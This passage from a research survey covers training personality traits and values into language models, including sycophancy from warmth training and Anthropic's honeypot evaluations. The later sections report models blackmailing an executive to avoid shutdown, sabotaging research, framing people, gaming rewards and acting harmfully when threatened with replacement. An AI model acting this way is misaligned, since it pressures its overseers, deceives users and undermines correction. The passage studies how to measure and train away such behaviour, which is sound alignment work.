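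The Myers-Briggs categories make it harder to tell whether a change in behavior expresses the trained trait. Krabbe and Shi (2026) acknowledge in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* that personality researchers criticize the test for poor reliability and validity. The typology also doesn't clearly predict how a Feeling type should choose between gambling machines, so almost any consistent difference could pass as an expression of the trait. In simulated sales, the Feeling version of Qwen2.5 3B walked away from 48.2% of negotiations, compared with 7.4% for the original and 0.3% for the Thinking version. We could attribute this to strong personal values, but if the Feeling version had made more concessions, we could have attributed that to empathy.

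Models trained toward a personality type don't always score as that type on questionnaires either. *The Better Angels of Machine Personality* (2024) retested 32 models from the *Machine Mindset* project and found that most scores matched the intended types, but the models rarely scored as introverted. The project's training data contained few examples for extraversion and introversion. In SPACE, introversion pairs from the same source still had some of the largest effects on behavior, which is easier to explain if the models learned something other than introversion.

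It matters to the support company why its assistant asks more questions, even if the questions help solve more problems. If the assistant asks them because it has become tentative, it may also avoid giving a clear answer when the contract is clear, and training it to be more considerate would not fix that.

### Learning from people's own writing

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, tried to make their examples more realistic by using text from people with known Big Five scores. They fine-tuned five generators, one per trait, on 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their authors' scores. Each generator then influenced how a general-purpose model wrote replies in everyday social scenarios. At each word, the researchers combined the two models' scores for every possible continuation:

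z = z_base + γ z_expert

Adding the scores z multiplies the probabilities they represent. Suppose the general model gives "great" and "fine" equal probability, while the generator makes "great" four times as likely as "fine". In the combined model, "great" is then four times as likely as "fine" with γ = 1, and twice as likely with γ = 0.5. The method produced 100,000 short exchanges, in pairs that share an opening line but have one reply high in a trait and one low.

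In the larger of two Llama 3 models, training on these exchanges changed scores barely more than prompting did. On a 120-item questionnaire, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 4.8 out of 5 when prompted for high agreeableness and 1.1 when prompted for low. After training, it scored 4.9 and 1.0. Prompting had left little room for improvement. The researchers also told the trained models which trait and level to show during the test, so their scores reflect both training and instruction.

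The study's reasoning benchmarks show why it helps to train in both directions. Supervised fine-tuning for high agreeableness raised the larger model's average from 54.5 to 60.4, and fine-tuning for low agreeableness raised it to 57.2. Nearly half of the 5.9-point gain from high-agreeableness training may therefore have come from something the two datasets share, such as practice with short replies. The 3.2-point difference between the two versions is a better estimate of the trait's effect, but it reversed with DPO, where high agreeableness scored 49.7 and low agreeableness 51.3. Conscientiousness had a more consistent effect, with the high version ahead by 4.0 points after fine-tuning and 10.9 after DPO. A prompt alone produced a 6.0-point gap, so part of this effect may come from the instruction.

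Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned language models on 2,467 essays by people whose Big Five traits had each been rated high or low. When the researchers reworded the questionnaire's instructions, the fine-tuned models' answers varied about 15–33% less, but they were not more accurate. Of the 32 possible combinations of high and low traits, no fine-tuned model in the main experiments reproduced more than two, while Gemma 7B reproduced three without fine-tuning. In versions of the models without safety training, the best result after fine-tuning was also three. Guessing would reproduce one on average.

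Matching all five traits is a strict test, because a model that got each trait right 60% of the time, independently of the others, would match only about 8% of the profiles (two or three). The low scores are therefore consistent with modest success on single traits. Still, they show that a developer who checks only the trained trait can miss errors in the rest of the profile. The study did not measure behavior outside the questionnaire.

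Krabbe and Shi did test behavior in conversation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 8B on about 582,000 examples, mostly forum posts from people who gave their Myers-Briggs type. The models then played pairs of characters, each with an assigned type, in three situations: choosing who would lead a meeting, planning the delivery of medical supplies, and arguing about a mask rule in a supermarket. Three judge models read the dialogues and guessed each character's type.

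Fine-tuning generally made the characters' traits harder to recognize. For Ministral, the judges correctly identified 82.0% of the original model's characters as Thinking or Feeling, compared with 73–74% of the fine-tuned models' characters. For extraversion or introversion, accuracy fell from 59.6% to 45–46%, which is worse than guessing. The exact figures are uncertain because the judges often disagreed with each other, especially about sensing and intuition. The forum posts also affected the models' style. For example, one character criticized another sharply at work, then signed off with "Love you lots!"

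These researchers' training data may explain much of the difference from SPACE. In SPACE, both replies in a pair answer the same instruction, so the contrast is fairly narrow. Rajput and colleagues' preference pairs contrast essays by different people, which vary in subject and in the writer's mood and circumstances as well as personality. Krabbe and Shi trained their models to imitate posts without any contrast, which encouraged the models to learn how people write on forums as much as how an introvert differs from an extravert. The tests also differed, because Krabbe and Shi told all their models which type to play and so measured whether training made them better at playing it, while SPACE also measured what the models did without such an instruction.

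### Training a whole character

Some AI companies train their assistants to have a consistent character but publish few details of how. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed a public version of the process and used it to give three small open-weight models 11 characters, including humorous, loving and malicious ones.

The researchers first write roughly ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads these statements and answers a set of prompts in character. The model being trained answers the same prompts without the statements. DPO then trains it to favor the larger model's replies over its own. In a second stage, the trained model writes 10,000 reflections on its character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tune it on these.

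Maiya and colleagues avoided self-reports by measuring what they call revealed preferences. They offered the model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary message from a user, and a judge model decided which trait the reply showed. From 25,000 such choices, the researchers calculated a rating for every trait, as chess organizations do for players.

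This test can detect unintended changes because most of the traits on the list are not training targets. For example, training Llama 3.1 8B to be loving made it less arrogant, and so did training it to promote human flourishing. But the flourishing version put more emphasis on ethics and was less sycophantic, while the loving version was gentler. A support company choosing between two similar descriptions of a kind assistant would want to know about that difference before deploying either version.

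Training also made the three models more alike, raising the average correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. They may have acquired the same character, or they may have picked up the general style of GLM 4.5 Air, which all three learned from. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, so it may have detected traits more easily when they were expressed in its own style than in another model's.

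The researchers report that the trained characters held up better against attempts to break them than characters created by prompts, and that the models' general abilities hardly changed. They aimed to change how a model replied more than what it said. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all declined, each in its own style. The support company might similarly hope that a warmer assistant would change its tone but make the same decisions about refunds.

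### Warmth, errors and sycophancy

Research on warmth suggests that training a model to change its tone can also change the content of its replies. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained models to give warmer replies and found that the models made more errors and became more sycophantic.

The researchers designed their instructions for rewriting replies so that the warm training examples would not contain worse answers. The instructions required each rewrite to preserve every factual detail, leave code, equations and quotations unchanged, and keep additions short. The rewrites were to convey warmth through empathy with the user's situation, reassurance, and an informal tone suited to a close friend. If the rewrites followed these instructions, errors added to the training examples do not explain why the models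 learned to make more mistakes.

Part of the reason may be that the instructions also called for "acknowledging and validating their feelings". Suppose a customer is furious that the company won't repair a water-damaged phone, which they wrongly believe is under warranty. A good reply sympathizes with the frustration and then corrects the mistake. Sympathy is easy to learn from warm examples, but ordinary conversations may contain few examples of comforting someone and then disappointing them. Warmth and agreement may also tend to occur together in text written by people, so that strengthening one in the model strengthens the other.

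In the earlier equations, both the intended disposition D and a readiness to give in, G, would have risen. If the company tested the assistant's warmth in new conversations, it could find a transfer ratio close to 1 and conclude that the training had worked. The company would be right about warmth, but only a test of whether customers received accurate information would reveal the problem.

Some ways of making a model more agreeable don't have this effect. In *The Personality Illusion*, an agreeable persona prompt had no significant effect on sycophancy. In BIG5-CHAT, the larger model was more accurate on TruthfulQA after training for high agreeableness than for low, by 2.8 points with fine-tuning and 9.0 with DPO. But TruthfulQA's questions cover common misconceptions and don't involve an upset user who wants the model to agree, so the benchmark could easily miss the problem that warmth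 creates.

The company could add training examples in which a warm reply firmly corrects a customer, then test the assistant with customers who are both upset and wrong. It should also test each mistake in a neutral message. If the assistant corrects the neutral customer but agrees with the upset one, the training has left its knowledge of the warranty intact but made it less likely to use that knowledge when a customer is upset.

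## Training on reactions that express one belief about the self

When training examples share several features, it is hard to tell which of them a model has learned. To address this problem, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Schema Coherence Inventory*, trained language models on short reactions that all express a single belief about the self, such as "I am incapable". They then tested whether the models favoured that belief in new situations or had only become gloomier.

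### Core beliefs and three explanations

The experiment draws on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory of depression. In this theory, a core belief is a rigid, general idea about oneself that affects how a person interprets events. It gives rise to intermediate beliefs, which are rules and assumptions, and to automatic thoughts, which are quick reactions to particular events. *Measuring Cognitive Errors Using the Cognitive Distortions Scale (CDS)* gives the example of a man whose friend doesn't answer his greeting. He has the automatic thought "she doesn't care about me", perhaps because of a core belief that he is unlovable. He may also have the intermediate belief that his friends will stop caring about him if he lets them down.

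There is considerable evidence that depression involves such beliefs and a shift in how people process information, according to *The cognitive therapy of depression rests on substantial theoretical, empirical and clinical foundations*, a reply to a critic of the theory. Wu and colleagues use "belief" only for a pattern in a language model's replies, and don't claim that a model believes anything as a person would.

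Suppose a model trained on reactions that express being unlovable then picks more "unlovable" replies on a test. This could have several explanations. If the model learned to associate certain phrases with certain situations, the effect should fade when the situations and wording change. If it became more negative in general, it should also pick more replies about being worthless or incapable. If it learned something that corresponds to the belief, it should pick the "unlovable" reply even when asked why a friendship has lasted ten years. In that case, the "unlovable" reply is that the two friends were never close enough to fall out.

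General negativity is a serious alternative explanation because narrow training often has broad effects. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model to behave badly in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Lulla and colleagues' training on narcissism also raised all three Dark Triad scores by similar amounts.

### The training

Wu and colleagues studied six beliefs in three opposed pairs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. They used five open-weight models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Before training any belief, they fine-tuned each model to talk about itself in the first person. For the main model, this training drew on the clients' side of counselling transcripts. This first step let them separate the effect of the belief from the effect of changing from an assistant's voice to a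 person's.

For each belief, GPT-4o wrote 343 replies to the same set of situations and questions. The researchers then trained each of the five models on each belief, which produced 30 models. They used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small set of new ones.

The training did more than encourage imitation. For every situation, it also compared the target reply with a reply that expressed another belief on the same side, for example "worthless" against "unlovable". The quantity to reduce was

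loss = imitation loss + 0.3 × max(0, ℓ(rival) − ℓ(target) + 0.5)

where ℓ is a reply's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). If the target reply averages −2.0 and the rival −2.2, the second term is 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. It reaches zero once the target leads by 0.5. Since both replies are gloomy or both are cheerful, a model can't reduce this term just by changing its mood.

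### The inventory

The test has 96 items, 12 at each of eight levels derived from Beck's theory. The levels are statements about the self; rules; automatic thoughts; emotions; ways of coping; attention and memory; explanations of events; and reactions to evidence against the belief. Each item consists of a situation, a question and six possible replies, one for each belief.

In one item, a close friend has read a message about making plans but hasn't answered for two hours. The "worthless" reply is that the writer's concerns aren't important enough to answer. The "unlovable" reply is that the friend is getting tired of the writer, and the "incapable" reply is that the writer can't even organize a dinner. The researchers matched the six replies in length and emotional intensity so that a general bad mood would fit these three equally well.

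The researchers calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives each of the six replies, without presenting them to it as options, and count the highest as its choice. Averaging keeps a reply from being chosen just because it is short. For example, a ten-token reply with a total log-probability of −20 averages −2.0, so it beats a six-token reply with a total of −15, which averages −2.5.

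The score is the share of items on which the model picks the target belief. A model that chose at random would score 16.7%. The score is the product of two rates: how often the model picks the correct side (positive or negative), and how often it picks the target belief when it has the side right. The six trained versions of the main model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 74.0% on the first rate and 53.7% on the second, for a score of 39.8%.

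Nine people with clinical training sorted all 576 replies by belief without seeing the answer key. They got the side right 97.7% of the time and the exact belief 79.5% of the time. In 88.9% of their errors, they confused two beliefs on the same side, most often one about worth with one about connection to others. Some of that confusion may come from the beliefs themselves, since *How mood shapes belief updating bias in depression* points out that themes in depressive thinking often overlap.

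### How much the scores rose

All 30 trained models chose their target belief more often than the same model had before training, by an average of 17.8 points.

| Trained belief | Average score after training (%) | Average gain (points) | Range of gains across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 29.4 | 16.0 | 5.2 to 27.1 |
| Unlovable | 25.8 | 11.0 | 6.2 to 18.8 |
| Incapable | 40.0 | 20.0 | 14.6 to 25.0 |
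| Worthy | 52.3 | 26.0 | 14.6 to 33.3 |
| Lovable | 25.4 | 15.0 | 8.3 to 21.9 |
| Capable | 34.0 | 18.8 | 16.7 to 21.9 |

The two beliefs about connection had the smallest gains. Even after training on one of them, models chose replies expressing it on only about a quarter of the items. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, chose "worthless" replies 16.7% of the time after training for that belief, the same rate as guessing.

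A gain over the untrained model could still come from a general increase in negativity, so Wu and colleagues also compared the trained models with each other. Suppose the model trained on "incapable" picks that belief on 40% of items, while the models trained on "worthless" and "unlovable" pick it on 20% and 24%. The first model's rate is 18 points above the other two models' average of 22%. A general increase in negativity would raise all three rates and leave this difference unchanged. Across all six beliefs, the difference averaged 17.7 points, and it was positive for every belief in every model.

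The trained models improved on an average of 6.2 of the eight levels, and the average gain at each level was between 11.4 and 24.7 points. But the training examples included at least a few for every level. When the researchers matched 333 training prompts to the most similar level of the inventory, 107 matched attention and memory, and only four matched rules. The average gain for rules was still at least 11.4 points, so training affected a kind of question that was rare in the training examples.

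The positive beliefs spread less evenly than the negative ones. At the level where models explain events, half the items describe a good event, such as a promotion, and half a bad one, such as a rejected piece of work. Models trained on a positive belief scored 31.1 points lower on the bad events than on the good ones. For negative beliefs, the difference was 6.7 points in the other direction. A model trained to express that it is capable often credited a success to its own preparation but was much less likely to explain a failure as something it could fix. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs a separate test. Still, developers who train on cheerful examples have reason to check what the model does when things go wrong.

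### Separating the belief from the mood

Wu and colleagues first tried to produce negativity with a prompt that put the model in a bleak mood and told it not to give a reason. This had little effect, as models chose a negative reply on 49.2% of items with a bleak prompt and 43.6% with a cheerful one. Beating such a weak control would prove little about training, so the researchers also trained the main model on 333 replies that express distress about circumstances without mentioning the speaker's worth, ability or relationships. They ran this training with three random seeds.

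| Belief chosen (% of items) | Before training | After distress training | After training on that belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 10.4 | 25.0 | 37.5 |
| Unlovable | 12.5 | 14.6 | 27.1 |
| Incapable | 22.9 | 20.5 | 46.9 |

For "worthless", distress training produced 14.6 points of the 27.1-point gain, just over half. A researcher who trained only this belief and compared it only with the untrained model could have mistaken the effect of distress for an effect of the belief. Distress accounted for 2.1 of the 14.6 points for "unlovable" and none of the gain for "incapable".

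The distress-trained models favoured "worthless" in all three runs, although their training data contained no statement of worthlessness. A model's preference for one negative belief is therefore not enough to show that it learned that belief from its examples, so comparing differently trained models matters more than any single score.

The researchers also trained five versions of the main model on mixtures of the three negative beliefs. They used the same kind of text but chose which belief to express in each situation either at random or by another criterion, such as whether the situation concerned achievement or relationships. These versions chose negative replies on 72–76% of items, up from 46% before training, which made them about as negative as the models trained on a single negative belief. But they did not favor any one negative belief more than would be expected from a general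 increase in negativity.

The share of each belief in a mixture did not detectably correlate with how often the model later chose that belief (a correlation of 0.03). Leaving a belief out may have had some effect, because the model trained on the one mixture with no "incapable" replies chose that belief in 26% of its negative choices, compared with 39–46% for the other four mixtures. When the researchers retrained a model on "worthless" replies alone, it again scored well, at 36.5%, so the mixing explains why the five versions failed to acquire a specific belief.

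### Similarity to the training text

Three items in an earlier version of the inventory used situations that appeared word for word in the training data, and Wu and colleagues replaced them. After that, only 1.7% of the 576 replies shared any run of five words with the training text. A program that compares the meanings of sentences still found close paraphrases among the training situations for 17 of the 96 items. The trained models gained 14.3 points on those 17 and 18.6 points on the rest, so the paraphrased situations did not produce the overall gain.

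The wording of the replies mattered more. The researchers divided the items by how similar the target reply was to the training replies for that belief. Training raised the main model's rate of choosing the target from 12.5% to 28.1% on the less similar half, and from 20.8% to 51.4% on the more similar half. The gain on the less similar half was 0.51 times the gain on the more similar half. This is not a transfer ratio, because neither half was in the training data.

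Familiar phrasing could explain this difference, but the more similar replies may also express the belief more clearly. The untrained model already preferred them, which gives the second explanation some support. The two halves also had similar proportional gains, with training multiplying one starting rate by about 2.2 and the other by about 2.5. Familiar phrasing probably contributed to the gains, but a 15.6-point rise on the less familiar replies is too large to dismiss as repetition of the training text.

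### What the models wrote

Choosing a prepared reply differs from writing one, so Wu and colleagues gave the models the same 96 situations and questions and let them answer in their own words. Three small judge models labelled each answer with the belief it expressed.

The trained models expressed their target belief in 61.6% of answers and a belief on the correct side in 94.4%. The researchers also compared each version's pattern of choices on the inventory with the writing of all six versions of the same model. The pattern was closest to that version's own writing in 24 of 30 cases, whereas guessing would give five. The result was the same when they compared only the three versions trained on the same side, so a match in mood does not explain it.

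The judges were much less accurate than the clinicians. On the inventory's own replies, their majority label was correct for 57.0%, compared with 79.5% for the average clinician. They recognized 90% of "capable" replies but only 22% of "lovable" ones. They also labeled 57% of the distress training data as incapable, even though those replies contained no judgement of the speaker's ability. A model trained to sound incapable could therefore get part of its score just by sounding distressed.

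The inventory was a poor predictor of how strongly a trained model would express its belief. Among the 30 models, the correlation between inventory scores and the share of answers expressing the target belief was only 0.10. Correcting for the judges' known errors raised it to 0.29, which was still not statistically significant. The weak correlation is partly due to imprecision, since a single run of the test can reliably separate two models only if they differ by at least about 12 points. A developer could use the inventory to check which belief a model had learned, but not to choose the version that would express it most.

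The free answers test conduct only in a limited sense. They are stronger evidence than another questionnaire because the models had to write without answer options, but the questions were still about the speaker's feelings, friends and work. Only a test with real tasks would show whether a model trained on "incapable" also gives up on factual questions it could answer, or describes itself as hopeless and then answers them correctly.

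### Prompts and simulated patients

In the five trained models, prompting was much less effective than training. A prompt describing a belief in detail raised its score by only 1.4 points on average, partly because of the earlier fine-tuning on first-person speech. In the original models, which had not had that fine-tuning, the same prompts added 5.3 points, but belief training still led to scores 12.5 points higher than prompting did.

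Prompting and training also changed the choice of replies in somewhat similar ways. The changes correlated at 0.20 when the prompt and the training concerned the same belief, and at 0.09 when they concerned different beliefs on the same side. However, the same-belief correlation was higher than every correlation with another belief on that side for only three of the six beliefs.

Larger models responded much more to prompts. Wu and colleagues gave four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a short statement of a negative belief. In free answers, the models expressed that belief 50.5% of the time. The advantage of training over prompting therefore seems to depend on the model. The statement named the belief in the same terms as the inventory's replies, which may account for some of the 50.5%.

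The researchers used the same four models to test six published systems that simulate patients for purposes such as training therapists. They used one patient description that comes with Patient-Ψ, one of the six systems, and 15 more written by GPT-5. Each description has one core belief and related rules, thoughts, emotions and ways of coping, but none covers attention and memory, explanations of events, or reactions to contrary evidence. For every system, the rate at which the models expressed the belief on these three levels was within 1.6 percentage points of the rate on the five levels that the descriptions did cover. With Patient-Ψ, for example, the rate was 42.3% on the three levels left out and 41.9% on the other five. If the models were only following the description point by point, they should have expressed the belief less often on the levels left out.

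This tests spread between levels more cleanly than the training experiment, because that experiment's examples touched on every level. It suggests that one stated belief can influence several answers, including ones the description doesn't specify. But the statement stayed in the prompt, so it could directly influence every answer. The result doesn't show that training on five levels would have the same effect on the other three once the examples were no longer present.

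One of the six systems, Eeyore, includes a version of Llama 3.1 8B that its developers fine-tuned to sound like a depressed patient. They trained it on 3,209 conversations related to depression, with profiles that list symptoms and distorted ways of thinking but not the core belief behind the patient's depression. Given the same patient prompts, the fine-tuned model expressed the core belief in free answers 9.6 to 19.6 points less often than the original Llama did.

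Its answers were also much shorter than the original's, as its developers had intended, with a median of six words compared with 68. A patient who says little may reveal less while being just as convinced of being unlovable. When the researchers measured the probabilities of prepared replies instead, the difference shrank to between 1.4 and 4.9 points, and they could rule out a difference of zero for only one of the six prompts. A judge who reads only what a model writes can therefore mistake a change in how much it says for a change in its disposition.

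### If the score were the training target

Wu and colleagues did not train on the inventory or use its scores to decide when to stop, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation for the gains. For the same reason, their results don't show what would happen if a developer optimized the score directly. However, the training was closer to the test than plain imitation would be. The second term of the training objective compared the average log-probabilities of a target reply and a rival from the same side, and the inventory uses the same comparison with new situations. Every belief-trained model had this term, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depends on it. Plain imitation of "incapable" replies might have taught the models more about sounding gloomy and less about the particular belief.

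The controls show how a developer could raise the score without teaching the belief. If the target were "worthless", training on distress alone would produce about half the gain.

A score based on two opposites would be even easier to raise this way. Wu and colleagues also placed each model on a scale between the two beliefs in a pair, such as worthless and worthy. Training on a single belief moved models 0.084 towards their target on its scale. For the mixed-belief models, they used the scale of whichever belief each model chose most often, and found an average movement of 0.083. The two kinds of training looked equally successful by this measure, although only one had taught a specific belief.

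Many trait scores, including those from TRAIT, have this two-sided form, so an assistant that became more pleasant in general would score higher on agreeableness whether or not it had become more patient. The support company could follow the inventory's design by writing several equally friendly replies to an angry customer: one that patiently explains the contract, one that grants an improper refund and one that offers only sympathy. A general increase in friendliness would then not make the assistant more likely to choose the first.

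## Training on test-like scenarios and training on reasons

The support company could also drop the prepared replies and give its assistant a chance to misbehave. For example, it could give the assistant a customer satisfaction target and access to the complaints database, and include a message revealing that nobody checks for deleted complaints. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot. The score is the percentage of runs in which the model takes the harmful option, so lower is better.

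The best-known honeypots come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In one, a model that handles email for a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several developers, including its own, sometimes blackmailed him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's attempts to remove this behaviour through training and examines which attempts also improved the model's behaviour outside the test.

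### Good behaviour that depends on the setting

A honeypot score seems harder to inflate than a questionnaire score because the model has to act, not just describe itself. But a set of honeypots covers only a few situations, so training could still result in metric manipulation. For example, it could teach a model to refuse blackmail when emails mention its replacement, yet leave it as willing as before to deceive people elsewhere.

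Anthropic had already seen good behaviour fail to carry over from one setting to another. When it trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety training consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, such training had been enough for models that people used mainly for chat, but not for agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program.

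The researchers considered three explanations for the blackmail. Safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, other training might have taught it, or safety training might have left gaps in which the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. They favour the third, partly because further reinforcement learning reduced the misbehaviour even in a baseline model. If that training had been the source, more of it should have increased the misbehaviour.

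They also tried changing only the setting of their reinforcement-learning exercises. In the original exercises, a user made a harmful request with little or no system prompt. The researchers kept the user's message but added tool definitions and more varied system prompts. The tools were useless for the request, and the model was still talking to a person. Even so, honeypot scores improved somewhat faster with these exercises mixed in than with chat exercises alone. A support company that trains its assistant to be honest in conversation therefore has reason to test the assistant again once it can edit customers' accounts.

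### Training on near-copies of the test

The most obvious remedy was to train on scenarios very similar to the test. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of situations in which an assistant has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as sabotaging a rival AI system. They then fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined to act unethically. The average rate of harmful actions on three honeypots (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

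The researchers then changed how the assistant explained its choices. They added an instruction to the system prompt when generating responses and removed it before training. The most effective instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves final decisions to humans. Training on these responses reduced the rate to about 3%.

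Both sets of responses decline the harmful option, but those written with the instruction give more attention to why. In an example written without it, an assistant that inspects ships' propellers talks mostly about vessel safety and its rival's shortcuts, and rejects sabotage in a single sentence. In an example written with the instruction, an assistant tempted to alter performance data works through its obligations, calls the change falsification, and decides to object through proper channels.

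Finally, the researchers built a "difficult advice" dataset, in which a user, not the AI, faces the dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security specialist at an electricity grid asks how far to raise the limit on automatic defences that need no human approval. The assistant declines to name a number, asks what caused an earlier automated blackout, and suggests ways to speed up approval without removing it.

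| Training data | Size (million tokens) | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, harmful option declined | 30 | 15% |
| Near-copies with ethical reasoning | 29 | about 3% |
| More near-copies with ethical reasoning | 85 | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1% |

Training on the advice data matched training on the largest set of near-copies, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. The two differed more on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on near-copies did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures. A transfer ratio is not strictly defined because the assessment and the honeypots use different scales, but for the near-copies it would be about zero on any scale, since they produced no gain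 on the untrained measure.

Memorized responses cannot explain why the advice helped, because advice about an electricity grid contains nothing a model could copy when it finds evidence of an affair. However, the researchers did not develop the advice independently of the honeypots. They began by giving Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action for its own interests, and asking for relevant principles. They also tried many datasets and compared their honeypot scores, so some of the best dataset's lead could be luck, although a fall from 22% to 1% is too large for luck to be the main explanation.

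### What the final rewrite added

The advice data depend on Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues produced the data in six steps:

1. They divided the constitution into sections.
2. Claude invented situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed and improved the draft.
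5. Claude answered it, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the conversation beside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

Leaving out the fourth step raised the rate of harmful actions from about 1% to 2%, a difference within the margin of error. Leaving out the sixth raised it to 19%. Conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore did little by themselves, lowering the rate only from the original 22% to 19%. The rewriting lowered it by another 18 percentage points.

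Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The reasons here are those the model gives the user, because the researchers had switched off its separate reasoning step in all these datasets. The experiments show that two datasets with the same good actions can have very different effects, but it is less clear which part of the better answers is responsible. A rewrite guided by the constitution may add reasons, but it may also make an answer more cautious, more respectful of human oversight or simply better written. Researchers could separate these effects by having Claude improve the answers in every other respect while leaving the explanations unchanged.

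Anthropic's released models provide a less controlled comparison. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were trained on the near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate close to zero, and Claude Opus 4.5, a later model trained with the newer methods, scored zero. But in situations far from the training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models, a gap that a buyer comparing only blackmail rates would have missed. These models differ in many other ways, so the training data may not account for the whole gap.

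### Documents and stories about the assistant

If models fall back on pretraining in situations that safety training doesn't cover, developers could try to change what they fall back on. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude treats the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction often would. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. It still misbehaved often when the AI was called Claude, so the Claude character offered only partial protection.

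Their method, synthetic document fine-tuning, continues pretraining on text that other models have written to resemble ordinary documents. An earlier experiment had shown that such text can change a model's behaviour even when it contains no examples of that behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote one set of documents claiming that Claude often earns high scores by violating the intent of a request, and another claiming that it never does. In a small Claude model, the first set raised the rate of this behaviour from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the second lowered it to 2.9%. The effects were much weaker after further, more realistic training.

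Kutasov and colleagues used this method to teach the constitution through imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discuss it. Training on more than 300 million tokens of documents, including some stories, reduced the blackmail rate from over 60% to 25%. Training on a large dataset with more emphasis on positive stories reduced it from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary but difficult conversations. Their narration explained why a character acted as it did and how it handled criticism or set boundaries. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents cut harmful behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered or whether any stories about a kind AI would have worked.

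The researchers also turned the documents into conversations in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant answers. Models trained on these conversations recalled the constitution less accurately than models trained on the documents. The researchers suggest that models usually learn facts from documents, whereas the conversations may partly teach them that the assistant makes things up when asked about itself.

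A model could learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check for this, the researchers compared experimental models and found that those with better recall also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. That correlation is weak evidence, because the models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could have improved all three results separately. The drop in blackmail is more convincing, since knowing the constitution's contents would not by itself change what a model does with a compromising email.

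The models also answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". This gap remained after training on high-quality conversations, and even Opus 4.5 had it. The researchers interpret it as a sign that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. If a support company's assistant has a brand name, questions about the named character could therefore give a misleading picture of how the assistant answers as itself.

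To test whether later training would erase these effects, the researchers gave four versions of a small Claude model reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour. One had received only generic fine-tuning beforehand, and the other three had trained on the constitution documents. Those three kept their advantage throughout. The reinforcement learning also improved recall of the constitution but not answers to the open questions, and the researchers cannot explain why.

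They do not expect any of these methods to stop a model from exploiting flawed rewards if its other training encourages that. Most of their experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and they warn that details of Anthropic's training may matter in ways they have not documented.

### The same examples with different lessons

Models can learn different principles from the same examples of good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using preferences about cheese. They wrote two model specs, documents that describe how a model should behave. Both contained the same preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a concern for affordability and the other by a liking for American culture. They trained one copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on synthetic documents about the first spec and another copy on synthetic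 documents about the second, then fine-tuned both on identical conversations about cheese.

Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper options in areas such as art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The documents alone had a weaker effect than the documents followed by the cheese conversations. The two models would probably have looked alike to a developer who scored them only on the cheese preferences they had both learned. A complete record of the fine-tuning data would not have revealed the difference, because it came from the documents each model had been trained on beforehand.

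Li and colleagues also applied the method to agents that discover they may be replaced. Their spec for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single exchange with a user, while the test required the model to use tools and notice an opportunity for harm in a long series of messages.

| Harmful actions | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
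|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of examples a model needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and on whether the examples contained written reasoning. But the advantage could disappear with enough examples. After training on many examples with reasoning, Qwen3 came close to zero even without the documents, so the test was too easy to show whether they still made a difference.

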